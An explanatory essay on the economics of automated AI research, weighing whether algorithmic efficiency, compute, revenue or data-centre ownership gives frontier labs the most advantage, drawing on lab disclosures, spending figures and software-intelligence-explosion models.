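# Compute, capital and revenue: who gains most from automated AI research

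## What automated AI research uses, and who supplies it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers: proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. Most of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The practice is recent. At the start of 2025, people still wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code. By August 2026, the company's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

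That percentage comes from a scale that Anthropic devised and published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary by Park (2026), reports that on the same scale Claude at least "collaborated" in more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it with full autonomy. About 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were active at once on the company's busiest internal platform. Anthropic graded itself, with an AI model as judge, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

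Automated AI research requires chips, data and money for salaries as well as ideas. Few companies can supply all of these themselves, which raises the question of who gains most from the research.

### One idea, from proposal to training run

A large language model is a very large set of numbers that training gradually adjusts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Researchers track its error, the pretraining loss, and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever worked.

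Suppose a researcher suspects that a different rule for adjusting the numbers would reach the same loss with less calculation. What happens to the idea? (The path below is a simplification. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divides a frontier lab's workflow into six categories and more than sixty tasks.)

Proposing an experiment takes little compute, the calculation that AI chips provide. It does take judgement about which ideas are worth testing, and people still make most of those choices, though fewer than they did. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model after training on correct answers.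 Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic also took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour and asked Claude models what they would have done next. An AI judge preferred the choice of Claude Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026, to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, against 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human choice had gone wrong, the results are useful for tracking the trend between models but are weak evidence of whether models or researchers judge better overall.

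Next, someone has to write the new rule into the lab's training software. AI has taken over this step more completely than any other. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and an automated reviewer checks each change for bugs before it is merged. The step uses inference compute (compute for running a finished model) and some of an engineer's attention. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks line counts overstate the gain.

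The small test is a pair of training runs on a small model, one with the old rule and one with the new. It uses experiment compute, meaning compute spent on testing ideas. Once a person has set the goal, an AI agent can do nearly all of the rest, often better than a person. Anthropic gives every new Claude model the code for training a small AI model and asks it to make that code run faster. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

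An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the lab repeats the comparison at larger sizes, and each step up needs more compute. AI agents help keep these jobs running. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours, where an engineer would have needed two or three days. People still judge the idea. Experiments that hold up go to the people who decide on the big training runs, and the aim then is to reduce uncertainty before committing the compute, as an Anthropic researcher explained in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*.

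If those people accept the new rule, it enters the final training run of the next released model, which uses training compute and data. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in its essay *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this run takes around three months.

At every stage of research, human labour now makes up a smaller share of the cost and chips a larger share. Anthropic says that writing the code, running the experiment and producing the result now take almost no human time but still take compute. This change has probably sped up research too. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace.

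### The inputs

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of this process. Its inputs are human researchers, AI researchers, experiment compute, training compute and data. Labs hire human researchers from a small and expensive labour market. AI researchers are copies of a model running on inference compute, so a lab adds more of them by giving them more chips. Labs use experiment compute to run tests and training compute for the final training run. The data consists of the text, code and graded tasks from which a model learns, which labs collect, buy or generate with models they already have.

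Labs can largely use the same chips for inference, experiments and training, and to serve paying customers. A lab that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas, unless it gets more chips or turns customers away. Labs disclose little about how they strike this balance, and Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found no public data on how much labs spend on inference for research.

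Economists measure the importance of an input by its elasticity, the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more experiment compute brought 0.4 per cent more algorithmic progress, the elasticity would be 0.4. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is near zero, adding more of one input achieves almost nothing without more of the other. A lab could then double its AI researchers and gain almost nothing, because their extra ideas would have to wait for chips. If it is high, better or more numerous AI researchers could manage with fewer tests, for example by predicting which ones would fail. Much of the disagreement about who gains is about how high the elasticity of substitution is.

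### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

If the new training rule works, it raises algorithmic efficiency, which means the lab needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If a model of a certain strength used to take 100 units of compute and now takes 50, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. A lab that still uses 100 units gets a model that would have taken 200 under the old rule. Its effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, is 200 units.

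A rival with 200 units of physical compute and the old rule would be level with the inventor. If the rival learns the new rule, its effective compute rises to 400, twice the inventor's. So a better algorithm can make up for having fewer chips, but only while the rival lacks it.

Algorithmic gains have been large. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for a single year's progress range from threefold for pretraining alone to tenfold for all of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite work that finds faster progress at the frontier (2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold). If that is right, some algorithmic gains are worth more to a lab that already has a lot of compute, and the advantage of good algorithms is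 harder to separate from the advantage of many chips than the example suggests.

In the software feedback loop, better AI finds better algorithms, which make better AI without any new chips. Forethought defines software as everything except compute, including training algorithms, improvements made after the main training, and data that models generate. The main delay in this loop is the time needed to train the next model. In the revenue-compute loop, often called a flywheel, better AI brings in more revenue from customers, which pays for more compute, which makes better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this second loop is clearly already at work in individual AI companies. They expect the larger economic loops to turn more slowly than the software one.

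### Who pays for the compute

A lab can pay for compute out of its own revenue, but until recently no independent lab with public accounts came close to doing so. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion and its spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The Chinese lab Z.ai took in $27 million in the first half of 2025 and spent $312 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute and infrastructure bill, which was $9.9 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). That implies revenue of about $17 billion in three months, nearly four times what the company earned in the whole of 2025. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's compute bill for all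 of 2023 at $433 million.

Investors and lenders cover the costs that revenue does not. Investors buy a share of future profits and lose their money if those profits never come, while lenders expect interest either way. The Chinese labs Z.ai and MiniMax sold shares to the public in January 2026. In October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before such a sale.

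A lab can also draw on the balance sheet of a larger company. Google DeepMind doesn't need to find investors, because Google owns it and buys the chips. An independent lab can get something similar from a cloud partner, a company that builds data centres and rents them out. The lab signs a compute commitment, a contract to buy capacity over the coming years, and the partner pays to build the data centres. These commitments can far exceed a lab's revenue. Anthropic's filing details some $800 billion of contracts for chips, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That is almost twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Both sides are betting on growth, and if it fails, the partner may be left with data centres that nobody is paying for.

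### Labs, hyperscalers and Google

Labs mainly produce models, while hyperscalers such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta own data centres on the largest scale, along with the land, power supply and chips that go into them. A lab can use an enormous amount of compute and own very little of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates compute use from ownership because some of the largest developers rent most of their capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably had the use of less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

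Google and Meta are both hyperscalers with frontier labs inside them. Google's DeepMind division trains the Gemini models, which compete with Claude and with OpenAI's GPT models. Google also owns data centres, designs its own AI chips (TPUs), and rents capacity to outside labs, including Anthropic. When a customer switches from Gemini to Claude, Google loses a sale but may recover part of the revenue through the rent Anthropic pays.

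### What "gains most" can mean

Gaining most from automated AI research can mean having the strongest model, making the most profit, or owning the assets that rise in value as AI improves. Those assets include chips, data centres, power contracts and shares in a successful lab.

The three often don't go together. In 2025 Anthropic had frontier models but spent more than twice what it earned. A chip owner can do well without a model when capacity is short. $5 billion of Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 was for short-term commitments, at prices well above those of multi-year contracts. A company can also benefit from a lab's growth without running it. Anthropic's filing describes a class of shares with almost no voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners". Forethought expects a rapid, software-driven acceleration to concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and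 algorithms, but different people may own the chips and the algorithms.

There are four main views on who gains most from automated AI research. If AI researchers can use one good method to find the next without waiting for new chips, the lab with the best algorithms gains most, because its lead keeps growing. The lab with the most compute gains most if AI makes ideas plentiful but the chips to test them stay scarce. A third view favours the lab that earns the most by automating other people's work, because its customers pay for its next round of chips. The owners of the data centres may gain most whichever lab is ahead, because every lab has to run its research on someone's chips.

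## The case for the lab with the best algorithms

The case for the lab with the best algorithms rests on the software feedback loop. If each round of improvement goes faster than the last, the leading lab may pull further ahead without buying more chips.

### The software feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider an AI that can do all the work of AI research, which nobody has built yet. They assume that the lab's hardware stays constant. The lab runs copies of the AI on its existing chips, and the copies soon far outnumber leading human researchers. The copies look for better network designs, training methods, data and tools. Some of their discoveries let the lab reach the same capability with less compute, and the lab uses the saved compute to build a stronger model. Copies of that model then take over the search.

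Each round starts with better researchers, but earlier rounds have already used up the easier ideas. For progress to accelerate, according to Eth and Davidson, software must improve faster than the required research effort grows. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the usual way to estimate this, a ratio r equal to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If efficiency tripled while research effort doubled, efficiency went through 1.6 doublings and effort through one, so r would be 1.6. Progress on fixed chips speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

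Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1. They compare growth in the number of human researchers with past efficiency gains in several fields. In image recognition, for example, OpenAI found that the compute needed to run a leading system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017.

They also consider two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. They reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments and training runs need in the past, and could keep doing so.

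### A forecast from 2025

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the argument into a simulation. Its central equation, with some constants left out, is:

speed of software improvement = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour, C is experiment compute and a is a constant. The exponent α is the weight of labour relative to compute. λ falls below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

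Davidson and Houlden keep C fixed and make L proportional to S, because better software gives the lab more and better AI researchers on the same chips. The percentage growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λα−β), so it rises over time if r, which equals λα/β, is greater than 1. If λα is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling of software takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, so the eleventh doubling takes half as long as the first. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the last.

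In the simulation, 30 AI copies replace each human researcher, and each copy thinks 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour, but Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become only 2 to 32 times faster at first, with a median of 8. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They guess that efficiency could rise by a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion before reaching a ceiling. They ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges.

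Davidson and Houlden forecast about a 60 per cent chance that the loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit more than ten. A "year of progress" means what chips and software together recently achieved in a year. They credit software with half of that, so three years of progress would require six years' worth of software improvement. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

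Nobody can test the forecast yet, because it starts from full automation, which Anthropic had not reached in August 2026. Since the forecast, research has sped up while people were still doing much of it. In its share-sale filing, Anthropic states that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Meeting the threshold requires capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it. This speedup still doesn't test a loop running on fixed chips, because compute has been growing too. Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

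An earlier acceleration is better evidence for the power of algorithms, though not for the loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a speed-up in three of four measures of capability and traces it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to do much research. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. The same advance may have caused both increases, reaching Anthropic about a year later. If so, a good method gave OpenAI the lead until Anthropic caught up and passed it.

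### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

The strongest recent support for the algorithmic view comes from Anthropic. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates of the compute used had typically been too high.

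Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their figures, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOPs for most of this year's Claude models includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) noted. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

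Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his other claim, because a lab can need relatively little compute to train a released model but a great deal for the experiments through which it learned to train efficiently. Anthropic's compute bill of almost $10 billion in a single quarter suggests that its efficiency did not result from a shortage of compute.

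Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that labs agree on limits to training and not cross them until they could monitor AI better. To show how labs might measure progress towards such limits, Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Labs usually keep these figures secret. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

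Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

This curve may not be reliable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces, which may distort the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the scores of finished models have not accelerated as much.

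*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) describes Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1, in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on a broad index of capability. The curves can't show which lab is ahead, because only their slopes are comparable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that each company tests on its own code, and that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, which lowers the loss per piece.

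Pretraining loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, well below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from what the company did after pretraining.

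The jump from GPT-4o to o3 supports the case for the lab with the best algorithms, because a new kind of training achieved what a much better pretraining result did not. But reinforcement learning also uses chips, so the method alone doesn't explain the whole jump. The loss curves are weaker evidence because they plot loss against time, not compute. Either a better method or a bigger training run lowers the loss, and Mowshowitz attributes GPT-4.5's low loss to its size. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

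### How fast efficiency grows

Comparing a lead in algorithms with a lead in chips requires knowing how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Published figures vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, across models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. It also found that extra compute contributed more to progress over that period than better algorithms did.

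Their estimate leaves out everything after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, placed many benchmarks on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been run on the same tests. They used the capabilities of finished models to estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

The evidence for the figure of tenfold a year is weaker. It is the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues give for all of training, and Davidson has heard a rumour that labs achieve it. He suspects that labs calculate the gain by comparing the compute used for this year's model with the compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab used 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model. This calculation gives a gain of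 a little over threefold. But some methods help only at large scale, so the same methods tested at the 2025 scale might show a gain of only 2.5-fold. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would get the smaller gain. Davidson thinks the difference is probably small, and wants labs to publish the data that would settle it.

Davidson and Houlden also use a figure of tenfold a year, but theirs is for effective compute, which includes the growth in chips. The 3.5-fold gain in Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is the combined compute saving that Josephson's team found when they added three known techniques to a small model, rather than a yearly rate.

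Catching up to existing models is faster than advancing beyond them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model's capability level falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that two unusually wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive the result. Without them, the commenter expected a figure close to those of earlier studies.

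These studies also count better data as algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every pairing of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true at frontier labs, part of an apparent lead in algorithms is a lead in data, which a rich rival can buy.

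### Trading months for chips

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, a simple formula converts a gap in compute into a lead in time:

months = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly efficiency growth)

A lab with a tenth of its rival's compute needs algorithms ten times as efficient to match the rival's effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that requires a lead of about 25 months.

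| Growth in efficiency | What it measures | Source | Lead that offsets a tenfold compute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | Pretraining compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 25 months |
| 3.5×, once only | Three techniques added to a small model | Josephson | None: not a yearly rate |
| 6× a year | Training compute for a given capability, from benchmark scores | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 15 months |
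| 10× a year | Rumoured gains inside labs | Davidson | 12 months |

A twofold gap is much easier to close. It takes a lead of about eight months at threefold growth, five months at sixfold and four months at tenfold.

Under the formula, a given lead in time is worth more compute when methods improve faster, which is one of the better arguments for the algorithmic view. A six-month lead is equivalent to having 1.7 times as much compute if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 3.2 times as much if it grows tenfold. So if automated research speeds up algorithmic progress for everyone, a lab that keeps the same lead in months gains a larger advantage.

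### Against a richer rival

Eth and Davidson argue that progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. They don't argue that the lab with better algorithms would beat a rival with more chips, and that doesn't follow from their claim, because the rival can automate its research too, with more AI researchers and more tests.

Suppose one lab has ten times as many chips as another, but the second lab's algorithms are ten times as efficient, so the two have equal effective compute. In Davidson and Houlden's model, better software makes up for fewer chips when a lab runs AI researchers, so both labs have about the same research labour. But the lab with fewer chips has only a tenth of the compute for testing ideas. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of their compute. At that rate, if the lab with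 more chips improved its algorithms sixfold in a year, the other would improve its own by a factor of 2.9 and end the year with half its rival's effective compute.

The poorer lab is at a greater disadvantage under a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. The formula models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so a lab with equal labour and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 per cent of its rival's pace. It would probably also find new ideas harder to come by, since it has already found the easier ones.

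A defender of the algorithmic view can reasonably reply that better methods may also reduce the compute that tests need. If the poorer lab can learn as much from one chip as its rival learns from ten, its handicap disappears. When r is above 1, the lab with better software also improves faster, so its lead over a lab with equal compute grows. But at Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, this effect is weak, and a large difference in chips could easily outweigh it.

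Good methods can make up for a large gap in compute, at least for a time. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. Josephson credits DeepSeek's methods, although the most important of them work best at large scale. These methods let DeepSeek manage without Meta's budget, but they did not stop Meta from reaching the frontier with an inefficient model by using more compute. xAI did much the same with Grok 3.

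Anthropic's success is a poor test of whether a lab can win through better algorithms. It trains efficiently, but it also spends enormous sums on compute, and its spending has grown faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic itself writes that the trend in automated research points to AI that can build its own successor "given enough compute".

The algorithmic view is most convincing when rivals have similar amounts of compute. Reasoning models may have given OpenAI about a year's lead over Anthropic. At any of the yearly rates in the table, that lead would have more than offset a twofold gap in chips. To offset a tenfold gap, a lab would have to keep its methods to itself for one to two years and, throughout that time, improve them as fast as its rival despite having a tenth of the chips.

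## The case for the lab with the most compute

A lab has to test an idea for improving its models before it can use it, and tests need chips. The benefits of some ideas appear only in very large models, and the AI researchers that propose ideas also run on chips. People who think compute will determine which lab gains most expect automation to make labs depend on it even more. If AI can supply ideas and code cheaply to every lab, labs will differ mainly in how many ideas they can test and how large a model they can build with the results.

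### Where research compute goes

The final training run uses only a small part of the compute behind a released model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went on basic research, experiments at various scales, generating training data and other work.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern in two much smaller labs, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both labs disclosed their research compute bills when they sold shares to the public, but not what their final runs cost. Denain and Wu calculated that from the number of operations in each run:

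cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds into hours. At 25 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips that can perform 10¹⁵ a second needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu didn't know the true utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from likely ranges for both. They matched each period's spending with the models that came out a quarter later, because labs pay for research months before a release.

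| Lab | Period | Research compute bill | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the cost of training the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu's estimate of MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent.

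These figures are also shares of spending, not of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers look for bugs. If OpenAI's experiments used chips half as efficiently as its final runs did, the final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the operations, compared with 10 per cent of the spending. Most of the money would still have gone on experiments. A lab with ten times the research compute can therefore try far more ideas before a large run, and can also make that run larger.

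Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, as Downing reports. Most of that went on research and development, and less than a third went on serving customers.

Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, and in September 2026 it also published a breakdown of its own research compute, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). The figures cover one week in July and separate safety research from everything else. Safety research took about 6 per cent of all research compute, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI carried out, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic considers these low estimates because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability. It also says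 that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training. If so, a lab with few chips is at less of a disadvantage in safety research than in the race for capability.

None of these figures proves that more chips would speed up research, since a lab might not have enough good experiments to run on them. A disruption at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that researchers there did have other experiments waiting. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week the allocation of reinforcement learning chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. It is harder to tell how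 valuable the other experiments were, since the researchers had presumably ranked them below the work on Astra.

OpenAI describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Coding agents probably helped, but OpenAI notes that its supply of compute had also grown a lot since 2025, so it's unclear which mattered more.

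Writing code faster has limited benefit if experiments still have to wait for chips. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering makes overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms depend on experiment compute as well as labour, and progress also comes from larger training runs and more data.

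### Methods that need scale

A lab with more compute can also get more out of the same idea. Josephson and his team divided improvements to language models into compute-independent methods, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which do little for a small model or even make it worse. They read the published designs of successive GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek models and picked out methods that developers kept using. They tested several on a version of GPT-2 about a ninth the size of the original. For each method, they measured how much extra compute the model would need to reach the same loss without it.

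Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, is compute-independent. It sped up the small networks of 2016 and remains common today. Multi-query attention, by contrast, became important only once models had grown. It reduces the memory a model needs to refer back to earlier text, but when it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. It saved no training compute in the team's own test.

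The largest gains came from the transformer, the network design used in today's language models. At large scale, it cuts the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson thinks compute-dependent methods may account for about 99 per cent of the total gain from better algorithms.

A simplified example shows why scale can matter so much. Suppose that the loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) under an old method and C^(−0.055) under a new one, where C is training compute, and that the two methods do equally well at 10²⁰ operations. To match a model that used the new method with compute C, the old method needs more compute by a factor of

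(C ÷ 10²⁰)^0.1

The new method saves nothing at 10²⁰ operations, where the factor is 1. The factor rises to 2.5 at 10²⁴ and 3.2 at 10²⁵, so a lab that trains with ten times its rival's compute gets about 26 per cent more from the method. Five such methods, if their benefits multiply, would turn a tenfold advantage in compute into a thirtyfold advantage in results, even though both labs know the same methods.

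The faster efficiency growth at the frontier that Cunningham and colleagues cite may reflect this kind of difference. At 2.5-fold a year, efficiency at the frontier would rise 39-fold over four years, compared with fivefold at small scale, where it grows 1.5-fold a year. A competitor with a tenth of the leader's compute would probably improve at a rate much closer to the frontier rate than to the small-scale one, because it still trains large models.

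Scale may also affect which methods a lab discovers. A lab that can afford only small tests may discard a method because it looks useless in them. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed, although fewer labs can now afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent gains and more than most outsiders can afford.

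Josephson's reply is plausible, but his evidence is thin. His team tested methods on one small model and relied on published work to judge how they perform at larger sizes. They measured only pretraining loss and left out reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress. Nearly all the compute-dependent gains they found came from the transformer and its descendants, so the 99 per cent figure reflects the importance of one invention more than a general rule about algorithms.

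### AI researchers as users of chips

If automation gives every lab plenty of researchers, human talent may matter less, but each AI researcher occupies chips while it works. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

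Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. For comparison, a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, according to Anson Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026).

Use has also grown fast. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the company's research department, measured by how much text the models produced, was 56 times as high in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling about every five weeks. Median use grew 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

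The supply of chips is growing much more slowly than internal use. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Internal use started from a low base and can't keep doubling every five weeks. But if it keeps growing faster than a lab's supply of chips, it will eventually take capacity from customers, experiments or training runs.

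Anthropic's own use of Claude grew 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to SnipVote's *Anthropic's internal AI use, at retail prices, now exceeds its employee pay* (2026), an AI-written digest of a Business Insider story. At the prices customers pay, that use is now worth more than the cash Anthropic pays its staff. The digest is a weak source for exact figures, but the trend fits other evidence that Claude is leading more of the company's research. IT之家 reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

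Retail prices overstate what a lab spends on its AI researchers, because they include the lab's profit margin. They are a better guide to what the lab gives up when chips are short, because it can't sell the computing time it uses internally. A lab with idle chips gives up much less.

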